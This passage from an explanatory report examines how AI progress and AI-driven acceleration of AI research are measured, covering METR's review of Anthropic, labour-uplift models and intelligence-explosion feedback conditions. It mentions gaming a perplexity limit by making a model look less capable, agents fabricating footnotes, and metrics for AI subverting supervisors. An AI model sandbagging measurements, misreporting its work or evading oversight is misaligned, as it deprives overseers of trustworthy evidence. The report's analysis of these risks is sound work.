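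Epoch AI looked for evidence in ordinary jobs. It mainly criticises GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI built from tasks in many occupations. Models matched human experts on GDPval soon after its release, but the economic effects of AI were still muted in February 2026. Epoch AI attributes this gap to the need for quick, repeatable scoring, which leads benchmark designers to choose tidy tasks with clear endings.

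As an alternative, a member of Epoch AI's staff gave AI agents three tasks from their own work. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The agent's site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. The second was to write a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the staff member still preferred to start again. The third was to move a finished article from one website to another, which takes a person about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste, and another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

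AI agents have improved a great deal since February, so some of these failures may be out of date, but the argument does not depend on them. Jobs change when AI takes over some of their tasks. For instance, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions before recording a podcast. If AI wrote better questions than they did, the quality of the podcast would depend more on how well the host followed up on the answers, a skill no one had thought to test. A benchmark built from a job's current tasks will therefore tend to predict automation too early, however realistic each task is.

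Some newer tests come closer to whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelance websites and has people compare the AI's work with a human's. In Andon Café, an AI agent owns and runs an actual café. Such trials are slow, few and hard to score, so they are better for checking whether higher benchmark scores have practical consequences than for measuring how fast AI improves.

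### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems could exceed human ability, with the limits changing over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this by perplexity, which doesn't rely on tasks, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

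Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. For a passage of *N* pieces, if *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next,

perplexity = e^(−(sum of ln *p*) ÷ *N*)

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity doesn't require human timings or graders, and researchers can switch to newly written text when the old test might have leaked into training data. Perplexity also shows improvements too small to turn a fail into a pass. Comparisons are fair only if the models are tested on the same text and the calculation allows for differences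 in how they divide it into pieces.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model can learn through reinforcement learning to plan, use tools and correct its mistakes without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also considered the measure easy to game. A company subject to a limit would want its model to look worse, and could do so by making the model's predictions less confident. If the probability of each correct piece of text fell from 90% to 50%, perplexity would rise from 1.1 to 2, even if the model's first choice stayed the same every time.

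Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make their models more capable without exceeding the limit. Anyone who used perplexity to watch for a take-off would have trouble seeing those gains. If reinforcement learning is behind the faster growth of time horizons since 2024, much of that acceleration might not have appeared on a perplexity chart.

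## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A capabilities index can't show whether AI's own work is why models are improving faster. AI companies publish many figures that seem to show this, but they measure four different quantities, and one can be large while another is small.

### From lines of code to the pace of progress

The best-known measure is the share of code that AI writes. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This share doesn't directly measure how quickly programmers finish their work. Time saved is measured by comparing how long a person takes to do the same task with and without AI. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work across everything they do. The pace of progress is how fast the resulting models improve, for example in index points a year.

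Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each day coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI now writes 90% of the code and makes coding three times faster. The work that used to fill a day now takes two-thirds of a day, so labour uplift is 1.5. Even if coding took no time, uplift would only reach 2. The company has no more chips for experiments than before, and half of its progress comes from larger training runs, whose size doesn't depend on how fast researchers work. On the assumptions explained below, the company's pace of progress rises by only about 11%, even though it could truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code.

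Averaging the speed-ups of individual employees doesn't show how much AI speeds up the company as a whole. If one team works ten times faster, but the next model also needs work from a team that is only twice as fast, the slower team's work determines when the model is finished.

A tenfold labour uplift is also much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done per hour as one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Researchers call this serial uplift, and the rest of this section uses "labour uplift" in that sense.

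### Working back from a doubled pace

METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra then calculated, in three steps, the labour uplift needed to produce that speed-up.

The first step separates research from chips. Cotra treats a model's capability as "effective compute", the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms:

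effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates on a logarithmic scale add up. Suppose effective compute used to grow by 2 units a year, with 1 unit from algorithms and 1 from training compute. To double the total to 4 units while training compute still supplies 1, algorithms have to supply 3. Algorithmic gains must therefore arrive three times as fast. More generally, if algorithms supplied a share *s* of the earlier growth,

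required acceleration of algorithmic gains = 1 + 1 ÷ *s*

If *s* is two-thirds, the answer is 2.5. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

The second step separates researchers from the chips they use to test ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

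rate of algorithmic gains ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If only labour increases, it has to be multiplied by the square of the desired acceleration. An acceleration of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a company needs ever more labour to keep up the new pace. It can hire people only at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the rest of the labour. Because the faster pace had already lasted several months, Cotra guesses that uplift needs to be around 10, but says it could be substantially more or less.

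| Assumption | What changes if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| AI caused the whole doubling | If AI raised the pace 1.7-fold, the first two steps give about 4 to 6 |
| Training compute kept growing at its old rate | Faster growth would explain part of the doubling, and the uplift would be smaller |
| Algorithms supplied half to two-thirds of earlier progress | If they supplied all of it, algorithmic gains need only double, and the uplift is 4 |
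| Labour and experiment compute matter equally | With a weight of 0.55 on labour, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4 |
| Experiment compute stayed on its old path | If it rose by the same factor as labour, the uplift is only 2 to 3 |

The last assumption matters most, and it is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while the company was preparing to go public, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Bot Mutiny (2026) reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It also reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic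 provided free use of its AI, mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that this covered the main stages of training, the computing power spent on each, benchmark scores of unreleased models, the company's own analyses of AI speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

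The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It rose 1.9 times as fast in the year since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9), so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that the pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

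An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7, and recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and was otherwise unchanged. METR could plot an unreleased model at the date when most of the company's employees gained access to it. Observers have to date old and new models in the same way, because using public release for old models and first internal use for new ones would make progress appear to accelerate even if it had not.

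The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the measured acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores may be distorting the combined estimate. The published figures are not enough to tell which is right.

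The comparison period also casts doubt on METR's estimate. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four public measures, using data from 2023 onwards. In all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. METR's comparison period began before Anthropic had any reasoning models, so its average mixes slower and faster months. That would make the year after October 2025 look like a sharper break than it was. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high, and adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

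### Chips for training and chips for experiments

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace, but only for the current acceleration, because it thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of it in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure.

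The obvious rival explanation is that Anthropic trained its models with more computing power. For this to explain the acceleration, training compute must have grown faster than before, because compute that triples every year adds the same number of index points every year. Suppose training compute had been tripling every year and supplying half of the old 15 points a year. To supply the additional 14 points needed for the new rate of 29, it would have had to grow about 23-fold in a year. METR had the company's records of training compute, where a change that large would have been hard to miss, and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

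The records rule out much less about experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips, since ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If AI multiplies labour by *K* and the company also multiplies experiment compute by *K*, then

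*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this increase and chips account for the rest, which would reduce AI's share of the whole acceleration from 80% to 44%.

If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI arguably caused both increases. But however one assigns the credit, Tadepalli's point has a larger effect on Cotra's conversion. If experiment compute rose in step with labour, a two- to threefold acceleration in algorithmic gains needs a labour uplift of only 2 to 3, because the company doesn't have to make up for a shortage of chips. The same published pace could therefore come from researchers working twice as fast or nine times as fast. Knowing how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew in the past year would remove most of that uncertainty.

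METR also reports that the models, working fully autonomously, could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". AI can greatly speed up research while people still direct it, so a doubled pace does not mean that AI research is close to running by itself.

### How far an outsider can trust hidden evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details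 of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Outsiders can therefore partly check the growth of the AECI, because the scores of released models are public and Anthropic's own earlier figure was similar, but they can't see the evidence behind the 80%. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another team with the same documents might have arrived at a different share.

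Suppose that when METR reads hidden evidence well, it has an 80% chance of concluding that AI is the main cause if it is, and a 20% chance if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that when METR reads the evidence badly, both chances are 50%. An outsider who thinks there is a 30% chance that METR read the evidence badly should use a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. The hidden evidence still supports METR's conclusion, but less strongly than it would if other researchers could inspect it.

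The outsider also has to consider incentives. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. None of this gives a clear reason to think the estimate is too high or too low. A company about to sell shares might like investors to hear that its research is speeding up, but it also has reasons to avoid a finding that triggers its own safety rules.

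### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it in a threshold. The policy sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

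Anthropic's statements moved towards the threshold during 2026. In April it said that with Mythos Preview it was still "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In August it wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

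A separate METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Shortly before METR's reports came out, Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

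Whether she is right depends on how the policy's wording is interpreted, which the data cannot settle. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. If AI alone has to double the pace and accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the figure to compare with 2 is about 1.7, and the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 to meet the threshold. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which could be higher than METR's nineteen-month average. However, the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could meet the threshold based on its forecasts.

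The interval for the pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic should act now depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. It should act now if it is required to do so unless it can show that the pace is below 2. If it has to act only once the pace is clearly above 2, it could wait for several more models, but about twice as much progress would happen during that wait as at the old pace.

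### Asking researchers how much faster they work

The easiest way to estimate labour uplift is to ask the people who use the AI. Anthropic's staff have given rapidly rising answers:

| Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|
| Heavy users of an earlier Claude model | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Median 4 |
| Anthropic staff, informally, autumn 2026 | About 12 |

Cotra remarks that the latest answer fits her estimate of 10 surprisingly well, but people's answers were a poor guide at the lower levels. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, wunan, quoted a thread whose author suspected that even the first set of figures was inflated. The second set conflicts with Anthropic's own account of its progress. In Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 4 multiplies software progress by about 2.1 if experiment compute is unchanged, yet in April the company said it was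 well short of doubling its pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one possible explanation, that the survey mostly records impressions and the overall pace would double only when its answers reached 40. If so, the article argues, Anthropic should explain this or let outsiders review its model in private.

A trend in answers could still be informative if the same people misjudged their speed by the same factor each time, but nobody has shown that they do. The factor may change when a new model changes which tasks people attempt. For example, an employee who now builds five small tools a week that nobody would have built before may count all five as a gain.

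Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how staff used Claude. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey results gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey's framing was a problem. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, based on other evidence such as its own evaluations.

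METR also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers about their AI use, and they reported an average uplift of about 2. The survey covers more kinds of work than a poll at one company, but it has the same weakness, because people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI.

### Trials that assign the AI at random

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on speed without relying on anyone's guess. In early 2025, METR took real tasks from experienced open-source developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they were about 20% slower when they could use it. METR (2025) also had an AI agent attempt a small set of the same tasks on its own. Its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

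The trial used models from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and agents have changed so much since then that the slowdown it found is out of date. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured still matters, because it did not depend on the models being weak. It shows that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of the effect in work they know well. Some of the error came from inexperience with AI tools, which is much less of a problem among Anthropic's staff today.

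METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools and reported new data on developers' speed in a February progress report (METR, 2026). By then the design had a serious flaw, because it depends on developers being willing to do some of their tasks without AI, and they had become reluctant to do so. The developers AI helps most have the strongest reason not to take part, and those who do take part can leave out the tasks on which they most want its help.

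This biases such trials towards finding no effect. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times faster and the other half 10% faster. If the developer submits only the second half, the measured speed-up is 10%. A small measured effect might therefore mean that AI is weak, or that it is so useful that developers won give it up. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa cited the failure of the design as evidence that uplift was substantial. That is a reasonable inference about the direction, but developers' reluctance to give up AI doesn't show how large the speed-up is, since they might also refuse to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant.

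### What eight times as much code implies

Measurements from company records don't rely on people's memories or on volunteers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic added that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

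Kwa (2026) tried to extract a labour uplift from this figure. The analysis is a personal one with which others at METR disagree. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else that researchers do, combined through a Cobb-Douglas function. If researchers spent a share *β* of their time coding before AI, code output has risen by a factor *M*, and AI gives no help outside coding, then

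labour uplift = *M*^*β*

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Extra code is of little use without more of the other work when the elasticity is low, but can replace that work more easily when it is high.

| Elasticity | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
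|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift depends little on how useful extra code is assumed to be, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If extra code were of little use, they would turn to other work, and only an enormous speed-up in coding could then explain an eightfold rise in code output. That speed-up would free many hours for the rest of the job. If extra code were very useful, they would spend nearly all day coding, and a modest speed-up would explain the same rise. These effects almost cancel when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to the observed figure.

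The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumes half throughout, while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%, a wider gap than any in the table.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than critical code, and allowing for this lowered Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, the eightfold rise in lines of code is a 4.4-fold rise in real output, and the uplift is around 2. Kwa doubts that padding explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when the number of lines was 2.5 times the old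 level. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level in the next two quarters. People may also write code they hardly need, in part because writing code with AI can be fun. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

After weighing these objections, Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with other work would increase it. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times more productive, the simple estimate of 2.83 would become 3.22.

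These numbers help explain how Anthropic could report eight times as much code in the spring without the pace of progress having doubled. In Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 2.83 raises software progress by a factor of 1.77. If algorithms account for half to two-thirds of all progress, as in Cotra's first step, the overall pace rises by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. METR's figures for the autumn give about 1.7. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that they use different data and that code output was still rising when Kwa wrote. If experiment compute also grew faster than before, the gap would be smaller still. A labour uplift of 10 or 12 by the autumn fits less easily, since it would mean that the uplift had grown about fourfold within a few months.

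### What companies could disclose, and how often

A few numbers that companies already have would improve each of these estimates. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics covering how far AI has automated research and how this affects AI progress and human oversight. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, mainly computing power, rather than staff. This share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. Another is how researchers divide their time. In Kwa's table, research staff spending 17% of their time on coding implies a very different kind of automation from their spending 83%, and a company could find out which is true of its own staff.

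Other metrics cover human control of AI, including incidents in which an AI system subverts its human supervisors. They would show whether oversight keeps up when research accelerates, which estimates of labour uplift cannot show. Chan and colleagues want companies and independent organisations to begin tracking the metrics, with support from governments.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is closer to measuring how much AI speeds up research than a count of lines of code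 is, but it is still a share of the work, so it has the same limitation as the share of code. If the 26% consists of routine jobs that never delayed the next model, the pace of research will hardly change when AI takes them over.

The measure of computing power could help settle Tadepalli's objection if companies report the computing power used for experiments separately from that used for training and for serving customers. They would also have to publish figures for past years, because the argument is about growth.

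How often companies report matters as much as what they report. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. If the pace of progress doubled, the six months between reports would contain as much progress as a year did before. Cotra earlier proposed that companies report scores from their best internal models every three months, which would shorten that gap. If the AECI went from the slower to the faster of METR's two rates, scores would be about 3.5 points above the old trend after one quarter and 14 points above it after a year. A single report could easily miss the acceleration, but four in a row would probably reveal it. Each report would also need to include the date when most employees gained access to the model, since companies can use a model internally for months before launching it.

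Outsiders also need a way to check the reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case in its February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for acceleration. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Several groups could then interpret the same documents, which matters because METR describes them as ambiguous. Mowshowitz goes further and favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

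Companies reasonably worry that detailed figures would help their rivals. Publishing ratios instead could reduce that risk. For example, Anthropic could report that its experiment compute grew fourfold in a year, compared with threefold the year before. This would reveal little about how it trains its models, but would help outsiders a good deal in judging whether its researchers are working twice as fast or nine times as fast.

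## Whether a faster pace of AI research will feed on itself

If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to, the company may have moved to a new steady pace, or an intelligence explosion may be starting. The argument that an explosion is near needs seven premises:

1. AI at the leading companies now improves about twice as fast as before.
2. AI's own work caused most of the speed-up.
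3. Further improvements in AI will keep adding research labour.
4. More labour will raise total research effort, even if the supply of chips grows no faster.
5. More effort will improve AI by enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.
6. Each round of improvement can take less time than the last.
7. AI will take over most AI research within a year or two.

The first two rest on METR's investigation of a single company and share its uncertainties. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes that investigation as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links, which correspond to premises 3, 4 and 5: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

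### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The simplest case is a company where AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model it with two numbers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^*λ*. But the company has also used up its easiest ideas, which divides the percentage rate of improvement by 2^*β*. After each doubling of software quality,

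new pace = old pace × 2^(*λ* − *β*)

The ratio *r* = *λ* ÷ *β* is the return to research effort, meaning the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use historical estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so *r* is about 1.39. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for *r* in one area goes as low as 0.73. The table compares the central case with one in which *r* is 0.73 and *β* is unchanged.

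| | Accelerates (*r* = 1.39) | Fades (*r* = 0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.4 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 21 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | about 8 years |
| Pace at the end | 11 times the starting pace | Less than a fifth of the starting pace |

After a year, the accelerating company would have completed 3.7 doublings and the fading one 2.3, so an outsider with noisy data might not yet be able to tell them apart.

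The central estimate of *λ*, 1.40, is odd. It means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries, but in the economic model behind these equations, *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were 1 and *r* were still 1.39, the explosion would still happen, but progress would take about 23 months instead of 17 to reach ten times its starting pace.

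### How the pace can double without an explosion

Today people and AI do the research together. For this case, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and chips. It requires

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1

Here *u* is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the ECI, and 6.5 is the number of points AI gains when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because software efficiency, research staff and chips for experiments had all been roughly tripling each year. The condition then holds if a one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive.

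Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when uplift was close to nothing, so each point added about 9%. This makes the left side of the formula, or the strength of the loop, about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

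A loop with a strength below 1 can still raise the pace a great deal. At a strength of one half, each unit of improvement leads to another half unit through better research, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. AI ends up progressing twice as fast as it would without feedback, and stays at that pace. In general,

final pace = pace without feedback ÷ (1 − strength)

METR's figures imply that AI has sped up progress about 1.7 times. If the pace has already settled, a feedback loop with a strength of only about 0.4 would explain that. But a loop stronger than 1 would also produce a 1.7-times speed-up before progress accelerated further, so the speed-up alone doesn't show how strong the loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Progress can be rapid while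 the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. The first two premises could therefore both be true without an explosion being near.

### How much research labour better AI adds

Davidson changed his mind most about the first link, which he now describes as "much stronger than I thought". Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and he would have expected so much additional labour to require a far larger rise.

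The feedback still looks too weak to sustain acceleration at today's level of automation. If Cotra's estimated tenfold labour uplift arose entirely in the past year, while the index rose 29 points, each point added about 8% to labour. The informal answers of Anthropic's staff, which rose from 4 in March to about 12 in the autumn, imply roughly 7% a point. Both figures are below the 15% threshold, which applies to total research effort, and that grows more slowly than labour if chips don't keep up.

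These averages may hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that each index point has recently sped up software research by a larger factor than before. The staff's answers show no such increase, but they are a poor measure of such small differences. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a summary of the longer paper of the same name, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in their model.

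The loop could also strengthen suddenly when AI takes over the last of the work. While people do part of the research, they limit the gain from better AI. Once AI does everything, research effort grows in proportion to the efficiency of the software, and the strength of the loop equals *r*. A company could therefore be well below the threshold this year and above it at full automation. The number of AI researchers could also be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. If a day of a researcher's work takes half a million tokens, that is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher.

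Whether AI can take over the last of the work is less clear. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI models will become central to AI development but expects friction to prevent runaway self-improvement. As a company puts more AI agents on a problem, they duplicate more of each other's work. Interconnects also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Anthropic said in June that fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

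### Whether chips for experiments hold research back

The evidence on the second link depends on chips for experiments, which METR's public report hardly covers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. On a strong version of the view that chips are the bottleneck, faster labour makes almost no difference unless the supply of chips also grows faster.

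In the first version of *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), posted on 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubled pace ruled out this strong view. On 18 November, Davidson revised this to say only that the evidence counts against the view's most extreme form, and added that Anthropic's hiring or experiment compute may have sped up. Tadepalli had raised the compute possibility as an objection to METR's conclusion. Davidson finds a moderate view more plausible, in which chips limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, but a twofold speed-up can't test it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Davidson notes that METR was not confident of this.

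The historical estimates of *r* may have the same problem. They come from years when the numbers of researchers and chips both grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to labour may have needed more chips. If labour accounts for only 55% of the gains, the weight given to it in Ryan Greenblatt's formula, *r* falls from 1.39 to 0.76 and progress slows even at full automation.

Whether faster AI research feeds on itself depends largely on whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as training runs grow. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves. They would let the same chips do more, but they would increase the effective size of training runs, and of the experiments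 needed, just as fast. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at doing so.

AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently values this labour highly. But the share started small, and if it keeps rising, it will eventually leave fewer chips for testing what the AI produces.

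### Whether more effort keeps improving AI

Davidson thinks the third link, from research effort to better AI, is a little stronger than it seemed. Causes other than AI probably contributed to the start of the speed-up, which suggests progress had become easier for a time. Someone who credits less of the speed-up to AI should credit more of it to this link, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. But if progress became easier because of one new method, such as reinforcement learning, it may become harder again once researchers have used up the easy gains.

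A more serious objection is that some algorithms work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs and much smaller ones in little runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute:

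capability = *T* × (the smaller of *A* and *T*)

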